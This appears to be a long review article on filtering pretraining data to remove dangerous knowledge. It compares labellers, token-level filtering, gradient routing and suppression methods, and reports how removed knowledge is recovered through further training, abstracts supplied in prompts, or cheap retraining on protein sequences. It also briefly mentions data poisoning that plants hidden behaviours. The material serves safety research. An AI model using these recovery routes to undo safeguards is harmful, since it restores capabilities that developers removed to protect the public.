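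The table also supports the main argument for filtering anyway. Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the other one, so including such data works only if the treatment holds. Maini and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because safety training applied after pretraining is brittle and harmful patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them. That matters most for models with public weights, since anyone can leave the steering out. They report that their approach cut the success rate of attacks on their model from 38.8% to 8.4%, with a modest increase in unnecessary refusals. But it combined filtering with several other changes to the training data, so those figures do not show how much filtering contributed.

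Maini and colleagues also do not think developers should simply delete what the filter flags. One of their examples is a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. A strict filter would remove the page, and a model trained on the filtered data would know a little less about the history of racism in the United States. Instead, they had a language model rewrite such pages to explain the harm, and the Duluth page became a conversation between a parent and a child. They produced 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. When a page is wrongly flagged, rewriting does less harm than deletion because the page's subject stays in the corpus, although its original wording, including any dialect, may not.

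## Filters for weapons and hacking knowledge

Filtering out toxic text can make a model worse at recognising abuse, and it doesn't reliably make the model harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two small models that Maini and colleagues had released, one trained on data filtered for harm and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model was only slightly harder to make harmful through further training, and it produced harmful replies more readily when the prompt contained examples of them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for knowledge than for toxicity. Any fluent model can be abusive, but it could not easily deduce precise scientific facts that were missing from its training data, and only a small share of documents contain such facts.

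If they are right, filtering out weapons knowledge could do more good than filtering out toxic text. It also depends more on the labeller, because one missed document can contain the same facts as a hundred removed ones.

### Anthropic's comparison of labellers

Few experiments trace the effects of several labellers on trained models, but Anthropic published one in August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data, and began with six labelling methods.

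| Method | When it flags a document | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted constitutional classifier | A language model with a written list of rules in its prompt judges that the document breaks them | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A model trained on labelled examples gives the document a high score | A model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | A copy of a model with extra training on harmful text predicts the document much better than the original does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
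| Holdout loss, prompted | The same comparison, except that the copy has harmful documents in its prompt instead of extra training | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| fastText | The document's words and word pairs resemble those of harmful examples | A very small classifier |
| Named entities | The document has a high density of names from a list | Text matching |

The team had no labeled documents for comparing the methods, so it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. Sonnet produced the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. A version of Sonnet that does not refuse requests produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used the biology part of WMDP as their policy.

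The team then calculated an F1 score for every method except the list of names, which it had designed to catch only some of the harm:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is close to 1 only if precision and recall are both high. The prompted classifier had the highest F1, 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned classifier at 0.94.

These F1 scores are a weak guide to how many harmful documents each labeller missed. An F1 of 0.96 is compatible with recall from 92% to 100%, and an F1 of 0.94 with recall from 89% to 100%, so the labeller that scored 0.94 may have missed fewer harmful documents than the one that scored 0.96. At the same error rates, F1 also falls when harmful documents are rarer, because precision falls. A labeller that flags 96% of harmful documents and 4% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.96 on a test set with equal numbers of each, but only 0.05 on a corpus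 where 1 document in 1,000 is harmful.

### The best labeller made the filter worse

Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team had the small classifier scan everything. They tested it alone, with the list of names, and with the prompted Sonnet classifier as a second step. They trained models from scratch on the filtered data and compared them with models trained on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models in each comparison saw the same number of examples.

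Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the trained model's score on WMDP. Adding Sonnet, the labeller with the highest F1, as a second step cancelled this benefit, and the filtered model scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one. Adding the list of names made no consistent difference.

Chen and colleagues tentatively attribute the result to *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to test a classifier and the data it later sorts. The F1 test consisted of answers to exam questions, which are far less varied than pretraining documents. Sonnet had also written the test documents, which may have made them unusually easy for Sonnet to classify. The team adds that the boundary between harmful and harmless text may be too subtle to describe in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples.

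The two-step design probably contributed as well. Developers usually add a second step to re-check what the first one flagged. Such a step can't find harmful documents that the first one missed, and any harmful document it wrongly clears goes back into the corpus.

Misses can explain why the filter achieved nothing, but it is harder to see how they could have raised the score. If a share h of the corpus is harmful, and a filter with recall r removes a share f of all documents, the harmful share afterwards is

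h × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

This exceeds h only if r is smaller than f. A filter that removed 5% of the corpus would have to catch less than 5% of the harmful documents, which is worse than deleting documents at random. Sonnet is unlikely to have been that bad, so chance or some quirk of the exam probably explains at least part of the increase.

### From 33.7% to 30.8%

For the final filter, the team used the small classifier alone. At the threshold it selected, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. That is a drop of 2.9 percentage points, but Chen and colleagues describe it as a 33% reduction. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% right, and the team compares only what lies above that:

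(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model's advantage over guessing was 33% smaller than the unfiltered model's. Subtracting chance is reasonable, but it makes the percentage sensitive to small errors because the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance. If the uncertainties are standard errors, one standard error either way puts the reduction between roughly 28% and 39%. At the same threshold, the team found no significant loss on any of its tests of harmless abilities.

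The experiment does not show how many harmful documents the filter missed. Team members read some of the flagged documents and found that they contained the information the team wanted to remove. That is evidence of good precision, but finding misses would have required reading documents that the classifier passed.

The test scores don't fill this gap, because the classifier test and the model test drew on the same source. The harmful documents in the classifier test were answers to WMDP questions, and the model test consisted of WMDP questions. If WMDP leaves out some area of weapons knowledge, a labeller could miss everything in that area without affecting either score. The check for over-removal has the same problem. The harmless documents in the classifier test came from MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, and the team used the same questions to check whether the model had lost any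 harmless scientific knowledge.

### A word list in front of a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues also used two steps, their word list and then a small classifier, a fine-tuned ModernBERT. But 91.6% of the 410 million documents in their main training corpus contained fewer than two terms on the list and went into the filtered corpus without further checks.

Since a document that the word list passes never reaches ModernBERT, the recalls multiply:

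recall of the pipeline = recall of the word list × recall of the classifier on the documents it receives

The word list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% on the team's broader test set. The team does not report ModernBERT's recall. If it were 90%, the pipeline would catch about 88% of the removal target (0.90 × 0.98) and miss 12%, which is more than the word list (2%) or ModernBERT (10%) would miss alone.

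The next table shows why developers accept this. It uses invented false positive rates of 8% for the word list and 2% for the classifier, and assumes that the two labellers make mistakes independently.

| A document is removed if | Recall | Share of harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| The word list flags it | 98% | 8% |
| The classifier flags it | 90% | 2% |
| Both flag it | 88.2% | 0.16% |
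| Either flags it | 99.8% | 9.84% |

If two filters made errors independently, removing only the documents that both flag would keep nearly all the harmless ones. In practice it keeps fewer, because filters tend to mislabel the same documents. In the last stage of O'Brien and colleagues' training, the word list alone removed 9.4% of documents, and requiring ModernBERT to flag them too reduced this to 5.0%.

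Because the stages' recall rates multiply, a low threshold can't make up for documents the word list misses. Raising ModernBERT's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5 would have cut the share of documents removed in the last stage from 5.0% to 2.0%. But even a threshold of zero would affect only documents with at least two listed terms, so the pipeline's recall could never exceed the word list's.

That recall is unknown for ordinary web pages. If 1 in 10,000 of the roughly 375 million documents that skipped the classifier belonged to the removal target, the model would train on about 37,500 documents that should have been removed, more than the 24,453 weapons-related papers used to define the target. Misses are probably most common among pages written in everyday language, because Llama was told to leave out common words when it extracted the terms, including words that the COVID-19 pandemic had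 made common. The team then kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the expert-sorted papers were in weapons-related ones.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, and then on a final 50 billion tokens with more scientific material. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, but first they had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of its questions right. They dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other models had all answered them correctly without seeing the question text. They also used a second format, in which the model doesn't see the four options and the researchers check which one it gives the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% in both formats.

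| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the last stage | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and ModernBERT | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and ModernBERT | Word list and ModernBERT | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Word list and ModernBERT | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

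All four filters clearly reduced dangerous knowledge, and the differences between them are small enough to be noise. ModernBERT therefore seems to have restored few documents that mattered for this exam.

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the question format. By Anthropic's formula, the model filtered with both labellers throughout lost 43% of its advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice questions and 93% when it could not see the options. Skill at taking exams may account for some of its remaining advantage on the multiple-choice questions, and for some of the 8.7 points by which Anthropic's unfiltered model beat chance.

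Another of O'Brien and colleagues' experiments supports this suspicion. They added training documents in which Claude had replaced correct biology with false statements, hoping to make dangerous knowledge even harder to recover. Instead, scores on WMDP-Bio often rose. False statements should not teach a model true facts, so the team suspects that the biology-like text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. A similar effect could explain the small increase in Anthropic's two-step experiment.

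O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' errors on the training data itself, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They argue that recall must be fairly high, since the filtered models scored close to chance on WMDP-Bio. That is a good argument for the knowledge WMDP-Bio covers. However, the word list came from a collection that includes the papers behind WMDP-Bio's questions, so the topics the list misses are the ones WMDP-Bio is least likely to test.

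Over-removal was easier to find. The team looked at a few randomly chosen documents that both labellers had flagged, and these included:

- a news story about oil prices during the pandemic
- an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled college basketball tournament
- French translation exercises, one of which mentioned drought monitoring
- a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering

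ModernBERT was trained only on English text, which may explain the translations. It also scored long documents in pieces and flagged the whole document if any piece exceeded the threshold. Longer documents therefore had more chances to be wrongly removed, as with C4's word list.

O'Brien and colleagues think their filters' false positive rates are probably high, although general knowledge barely suffered. Their test of harmless biology leaves out virology and medical genomics because these overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. Over-removal is also most likely in these subjects, so training could lose a considerable amount of legitimate virology. Removing only the flagged tokens would probably preserve some of it, since *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that this damages harmless abilities less than removing whole documents.

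### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Filtering left a fairly durable gap in the models' knowledge. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on weapons-related papers, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

Filtering offered no protection when the missing knowledge came from outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of weapons-related papers, then tested the models on them with and without the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, both filtered and unfiltered models answered well. This matters because many models can now search the web.

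*Circuit breaking*, a form of training that scrambles a finished model's internal activations on harmful material, prevented the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences worked when attackers both trained the model further and gave it the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the right paper may gain little from the model.

Better labelling would not have helped here. A model trained on a perfectly filtered corpus can still read what a user gives it.

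### Kimi K3.1 Pro and other companies' filters

Commercial developers also filter for dangerous knowledge but publish little about it. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others had disclosed about removing harmful content from pretraining data. They found no precise account of what any company had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result.

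In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot revealed more about the effect of its filtering when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish by November 4. Maier (2026) summarises the announcement in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot had noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws during later training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. The company attributed this to security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the public version's training but kept general programming tasks.

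Moonshot also trained a version without the removal and compared the two on an in-house test, which gives a model three attempts to exploit each flaw in a set of recently disclosed ones. Constantin (2026) lists the company's results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
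| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Allowing three attempts may hide part of the effect. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, the two results would correspond to success rates of about 54% and 43% per attempt.

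So much ability may have remained because Moonshot's labeller missed a lot of security material, or because the model learned to exploit flaws mainly from ordinary programming material, which Moonshot deliberately kept. The announcement does not help to decide between these explanations. As Maier notes, it contains no information about the training data, so it is unclear how Moonshot picked out the security material and how much it found.

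Outside testers cannot measure the filter's effect, because that requires testing both the released K3.1 Pro and the version without the removal, which only Moonshot has. NIST, the US standards agency, tested the older Kimi K3 on a different set of tasks, called ExploitBench, and measured a score of 32%. It could test only the released version of K3.1 Pro in the same way.

### Protein models, where the labels are almost certain

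In biology, researchers can test a filter with almost no labelling errors. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, as other language models learn from text. Public databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so a developer who wants to remove viral proteins can look up the label.

Wei, Siegel and Henderson explain in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that filtering is already the usual safeguard for open biological models. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

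*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) measures the effect of filtering viral proteins out of training data. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without those proteins.

They classified a sequence as viral if NCBI Taxonomy, a public catalogue of organisms, listed its source as a virus, so they did not need a learned classifier. For narrower filters, such as one that removed only viruses that infect people, they looked up each virus family's hosts in a second database. They also made some corrections by hand, mostly to their list of dangerous pathogens. One correction added three viruses that cause disease in people but had no human host on record. Even a curated database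 can have gaps, but the filter that removed all viruses did not depend on host records.

That filter removed 434,907 sequences, 0.9% of the data, and its effect was selective. In one test, models predicted which mutations damage a protein. The researchers scored each model by the correlation between its ranking of the mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement. For the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation by 0.124 on viral proteins and left it almost unchanged on other proteins.

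A broader filter also deliberately removed 1.9 million non-viral sequences because they resembled viral ones. This too did almost no harm, changing the models' average loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.006. Evidently, the models could learn enough from the non-viral proteins that remained. A text filter that removed harmless documents on a closely related subject might do more harm.

Even with almost perfect labels, filtering left the models with some ability to work with viral proteins. As the filtered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their predictions of viral mutations improved 36% as much as those of the unfiltered models, although the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%). The filtered models had never trained on a viral protein, so they must have learned this from other proteins.

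The researchers then trained a filtered model further on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed. This closed 63% of the original gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. Computer code is very different from proteins, but these results make it more plausible that Kimi K3.1 Pro would have kept much of its hacking ability even with a perfect labeller.

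The effect also varied greatly between viruses. In the largest model, the retrovirus family accounted for about 77.5% of the total damage to the model's ability to predict viral sequences. Predictions of mutations hardly changed for two other families. Averaging over all viruses would hide this variation, just as averaging hides the kinds of content a labeller tends to miss.

Removing only some virus families from the training data mainly hurt performance on those families, at least in the 650-million-parameter model. The models needed data on a family to become good at predicting its sequences. If a labeller missed one family completely, the trained model would therefore probably keep most of its ability on that family, however well the labeller did on the others.

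Someone with the removed sequences could also undo the filter's effect. Further training on them restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' long training attacks on a text model would cost only about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the data to be harder, since WMDP's makers spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions. Most of the relevant protein sequences, however, are public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* therefore treats filtering of open biological models as a way to slow or deter misuse, not block it, and warns that language models can help people undo the filtering.

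## Experiments that put wrong labels into pretraining on purpose

Maiwald and colleagues chose a subject where the labels were almost certainly correct. Other researchers start with labels they trust, corrupt or hide some of them on purpose, and measure what the trained model learns as a result. This lets them set the number of documents the labeller misses, which nobody knows in an ordinary filtering experiment.

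The experiments need many training runs, so the models are small. Most have between 8 million and 1 billion parameters, and the largest have a few billion. Tests can't detect weapons knowledge in models this small, so researchers remove a harmless subject instead, such as medicine, biology or Spanish.

### Filtering words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tried to train models that were poor at medicine but still competent in biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge and biology for related, legitimate knowledge. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

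The experiments compared a filter that drops whole documents with two filters that act on single tokens. *Loss masking* lets the model read a medical token but not learn to predict it. *Removal* also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

A token filter needs a label for every token, and large collections of text labelled in this way hardly exist. Rathi and Radford took their labels from the inside of another model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's internal activations down into thousands of features, each of which responds to only a few kinds of text. The labelling had four steps:

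1. Claude 3.5 Haiku described each of about 16,000 features in words. One description was "references to health and medical information".
2. Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. The researchers discarded features whose descriptions fitted them poorly, which left 600 medical ones.
3. A token counted as medical if at least two medical features responded to it strongly. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
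4. The researchers trained a small classifier on 8.2 million tokens labelled in this way and ran it over the whole corpus.

An error at any step carries over to the next. For example, if Haiku misdescribes a feature, the result is a systematic error that can affect every token the feature responds to. The final classifier disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, but those labels were noisy, so the classifier's true error rate is unknown.

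Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a *compute slowdown*:

slowdown = C(filtered) / C(unfiltered)

The slowdown is the computation spent on training the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, it was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

The researchers gave larger models proportionally more data, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters (1.8 billion divided by √7,000). With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model would have about 330 million parameters.

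The figure of 7,000 is probably less exact than it looks. No model in the main series was as small as 22 million parameters, so the calculation seems to extend the curve beyond the models Rathi and Radford trained. A model that was never trained to predict medical words also gives them very low probabilities, which can inflate its loss even if it has learned some medicine. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the models on exams. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and token filtering reduced their biology performance only slightly.

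The document classifier had a better F1 score than the token classifier, 0.94 against 0.89. It made a worse filter because a document filter must keep or drop each document whole. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, so the model still learned some medicine from many of the documents that passed. Only half of the tokens the filter removed were medical. Perfect document labels would not have solved either problem. Among token classifiers that removed the same share of tokens, better classifiers made better filters.

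The token-filtered models could still tell medical from non-medical text, whereas models trained on little toxic text are worse at recognising it. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with token removal refused twice as many of them as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model learned the distinction poorly and refused medical and other questions at similar rates. The researchers suspect that a token-filtered model only has to detect that the words are unfamiliar. Consistent with this, the token-filtered models were much worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar.

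### Random mistakes and a very low threshold

To see how much labelling errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share of their classifier's labels, so that some medical tokens counted as harmless and some harmless ones as medical. If the classifier is right with probability a and the flip rate is r, then

error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

because a label ends up correct if it was right and stayed the same, or was wrong and got flipped. With a = 0.89, flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%.

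They then trained models with up to 521 million parameters on data filtered with each set of labels. The first few points of extra error weakened the filter most, and additional error had little effect once the labels were bad.

Flipping 5% of labels puts 5% of the flagged tokens back into training and removes 5% of the rest. Losing a random 5% of harmless text has very little effect on a model, so the returned medical tokens probably caused most of the damage. A model tends to learn more from its first examples of a subject than from later ones, which would explain why the damage rises steeply at first and then levels off.

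Rathi and Radford's remedy for a poor classifier is a very low threshold. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text and much of the harmless text, but a large enough model can learn what it needs from the harmless text that remains. In their tests, stricter filters brought large enough models closer to the ideal of lacking only medical knowledge. But the models also got worse at everything, including the subjects they were supposed to keep. A developer with plenty of data and computation might accept this.

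A developer can also improve the classifier. Unlike the filtered model, the classifier trains on the labels themselves and can correct some of their errors. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained weak classifiers on top of a 13-million-parameter model, used them to label new text, and trained stronger classifiers on the result. The stronger token classifier was more accurate than the weak one that produced its labels, but the stronger document classifier was less accurate than its weak counterpart. Rathi and Radford do not explain the difference, but the number of labels may be part of the reason. Their 128,000 documents supplied one label each for the document classifier but millions of labels for the token classifier, which gives random errors more chance to average out.

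The initial token labels can also be very crude. When Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole documents or sentences and each token took the label of its document or sentence, the resulting token classifiers were only slightly worse filters.

Timing matters as well as accuracy. Starting the filter only after 40% of training made it about ten times less effective. Before then, the model trained on all the medical text, as if the labeller had missed all of it.

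### Steering missed text into a removable part

If the labeller misses a document, a filter leaves it in the training data, but gradient routing can still direct most of the document's effect into the part of the network that the developer later deletes.

As a model learns to predict each token of a text, the training program calculates *gradients*, which indicate how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. *Gradient Routing* multiplies these gradients by weights that depend on the text, so the developer can choose which parameters a text can change. Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM).

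In their first test, they tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and in Spanish translation. In every layer, they reserved for Spanish 1 of 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of 2,048 hidden units, which process each token separately. They then treated three groups of stories differently.

| Stories | Parameters that make the prediction | Parameters that learn from it |
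|---|---|---|
| Flagged as Spanish | All | Only the set-aside ones |
| Confidently labelled as English | All except the set-aside ones | All except the set-aside ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second group trains the rest of the network to work without the set-aside parameters. After training, the developer sets those parameters to zero, which removes most of the model's ability to use Spanish.

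Spanish stories that the labeller misses go into the unlabelled group, where any parameter may learn from them. They still do little harm, because the flagged stories have already taught the set-aside parameters Spanish, while the rest of the network has had little chance to learn it. The model therefore relies mainly on the set-aside parameters to predict an unlabelled Spanish story. The gradients are strongest there, so those parameters learn most of what the story teaches. This makes them better at Spanish, and they learn an even larger share of the next missed story. Researchers call this effect *absorption*.

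Shilov and colleagues checked the explanation by measuring the gradients. Spanish text changed the set-aside parameters much more, relative to their size, than it changed the rest of the network. English text did the opposite. However, both languages changed the rest of the network by similar amounts, so gradient size does not fully explain why that part learned so little Spanish. The team suspects that gradient direction matters too.

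To imitate a labeller's misses, the team moved a random share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group. A filter would pass these stories, so they compared SGTM with a model trained on everything the filter let through. Even a small share of missed stories taught the filtered model a good deal of Spanish, while the SGTM model got better at it much more slowly. They measured this as *leakage*:

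leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / Spanish tokens the labeller missed

When the labeller missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the SGTM model ended up only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is a leakage of 0.7%, compared with 100% by definition for a filter. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when the labeller missed up to 40% of the Spanish text, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

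SGTM made the model's English somewhat worse. With 1% of the Spanish text missed, the finished SGTM model was about as good at English as the filtered model was after 80% of its training. Shilov and colleagues also tried many combinations of recall and false positive rate, and SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering at almost every recall below 100%. Its disadvantage in English shrank as the classifier got worse, so SGTM is most useful to developers with poor classifiers.

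### Biology in Wikipedia

Languages are easy to tell apart, so Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's classifier assigns topics to whole articles, and an article on medicine or chemistry often contains some biology. The labels therefore already had realistic gaps, so the researchers added no artificial errors.

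They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. For each model, the table shows the percentage of compute that an unfiltered model could have saved and still matched it. A figure of 95% means the unfiltered model needed only one-twentieth of its compute, which is a compute slowdown of 20.

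| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology. The difference between 95% and 99% is substantial because they correspond to 20-fold and roughly 100-fold slowdowns. SGTM preserved far more of the related subjects than the strict filter, but much less than the weak filter, which removed nearly as much biology as SGTM. Whether the extra removal is worth losing more of the related subjects depends on how dangerous the remaining biology knowledge would be.

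Shilov and colleagues equate SGTM's loss of general knowledge with losing 5% of training computation in one place and 6% in another. The loss is larger when measured against filtering, because the filtered models were trained on additional general articles with the computation saved on biology. That extra training also explains the filtered models' negative figures.

The team then trained each model further on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. They included RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal activations on the forget domain.

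| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM was as durable as strict filtering and took seven times as much text to undo as RMU. A model that is worse in general might also relearn more slowly, so the team repeated the test with filtered models stopped early to match SGTM's general knowledge. SGTM still took about as long as the weak filter to reach the target, but its biology knowledge came back faster at first, which suggests that SGTM had hidden some of that knowledge without erasing it.

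### Modules that a developer can switch off separately

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several forget domains at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of neurons to every layer for each domain. The domains in the main experiment were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, represented by the programming language Lisp. A developer could give a vetted biosecurity laboratory the model with the virology module and delete that module for everyone else. Four modules allow 16 combinations from a single training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each combination.

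GRAM is less strict than SGTM because, in the main experiment, the shared part of the network also learned from about half of the flagged batches. This made the model better at the forget domains when their modules were switched on. With accurate labels, deleting a module still removed about as much knowledge as filtering did. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

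The researchers then hid the labels of half the training data. They compared each method's model with the unfiltered model at the point in training when the two were equally good at the forget domains. The unfiltered model reached that point 85% of the way through its training for the filtered model, which trained on all the unlabelled text, and 60% of the way through for GRAM.

Filtering out half of the removal target set the model back by only 15% of its training, which suggests that low recall can greatly weaken a filter. GRAM set the model back by 60%, which still leaves plenty of knowledge. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption but did not test this directly.

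Both GRAM and SGTM dealt with misses chosen at random. A randomly missed virology paper resembles many flagged papers, so the virology module is already good at predicting it. If a labeller misses every virology paper written in everyday language, the module learns from none of them, and its advantage over the rest of the network may be much smaller. The Wikipedia test included some systematic gaps, but the researchers did not control them. Roland and colleagues list errors that depend on the data as an open question. Gradient routing is promising but unproven for a developer who knows that their labeller misses a particular kind of document.

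### Training against the flagged text

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained the model to be worse at predicting some of the flagged text, whereas filters discard such text and gradient routing confines what the model learns from it. They removed the most medical documents, 20% of a corpus, and trained normally on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of this kind on a batch of the removed text, which added about 2% to the computation.

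The next table shows how much further training on medical papers, in millions of tokens, each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model does.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
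| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, undoing DETER took 20 times as much text as undoing filtering alone. That was still only about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on, so needing more text would hardly stop a determined attacker.

When a filter wrongly removes a biology document, the model loses the chance to learn from it. With DETER, the model may also learn to predict such text badly. A missed medical document stays in the ordinary training data and is also absent from the text that the model trains against. Suppression can still offset some of these misses if its effect spreads beyond the documents it uses. The results suggest that the effect spreads, since the models also got worse at medical papers and exam questions from other sources.

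Glarou and Jaggi therefore used two thresholds. They set a low one for removal, to catch as many medical documents as possible, and a higher one for suppression, to select only the highest-scoring documents, which made up 5% of the corpus. The classifier had 94% precision and 51% recall at the higher threshold. A developer can accept this low recall for suppression because the ordinary filter still removes many of the other medical documents.

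The design is sensible, but Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the classifier's accuracy, so they did not measure the effects of labelling errors that they argue for. Suppression did make the models worse at biology. At 113 million parameters, the loss on biology exam answers rose by 1.01, compared with 0.49 for filtering alone. At 1.03 billion parameters, where they used weaker suppression, the increases were 0.59 and 0.44. Some of this harm may come from false positives and some from the overlap between the two subjects. The same classifier also chose some of the test documents, so those tests could miss the same material it misses, although the medical papers and exams came from elsewhere.

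### Do larger models need better labellers?

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the compute slowdown increased with model size for both token and document filtering. Roland and colleagues found the same pattern for both filtering and GRAM in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suspect that small models improve on virology mostly by getting better at language in general, which they can learn from any text, while larger models gain more from facts specific to virology, which a filtered model doesn't see.

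These results compare each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size, and the unfiltered models improve quickly as they grow. Roland and colleagues point out that larger filtered models are still better, in absolute terms, at the subjects filtering was meant to remove. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models also got better at predicting viral mutations as they grew, even though they were trained on no viral proteins. Filtering can therefore become more effective by the relative measure while the finished model, which is what people might misuse, becomes more dangerous.

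Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models need more accurate classifiers. If recall stays the same and the corpus becomes ten times as large, ten times as many harmful documents get through. They cite data-poisoning experiments in which the number of documents attackers needed to plant in the training data to give a model a hidden behaviour stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. The comparison is imperfect, because attackers design those documents to teach one simple behaviour. Documents that a filter misses may teach a complicated skill much less efficiently.

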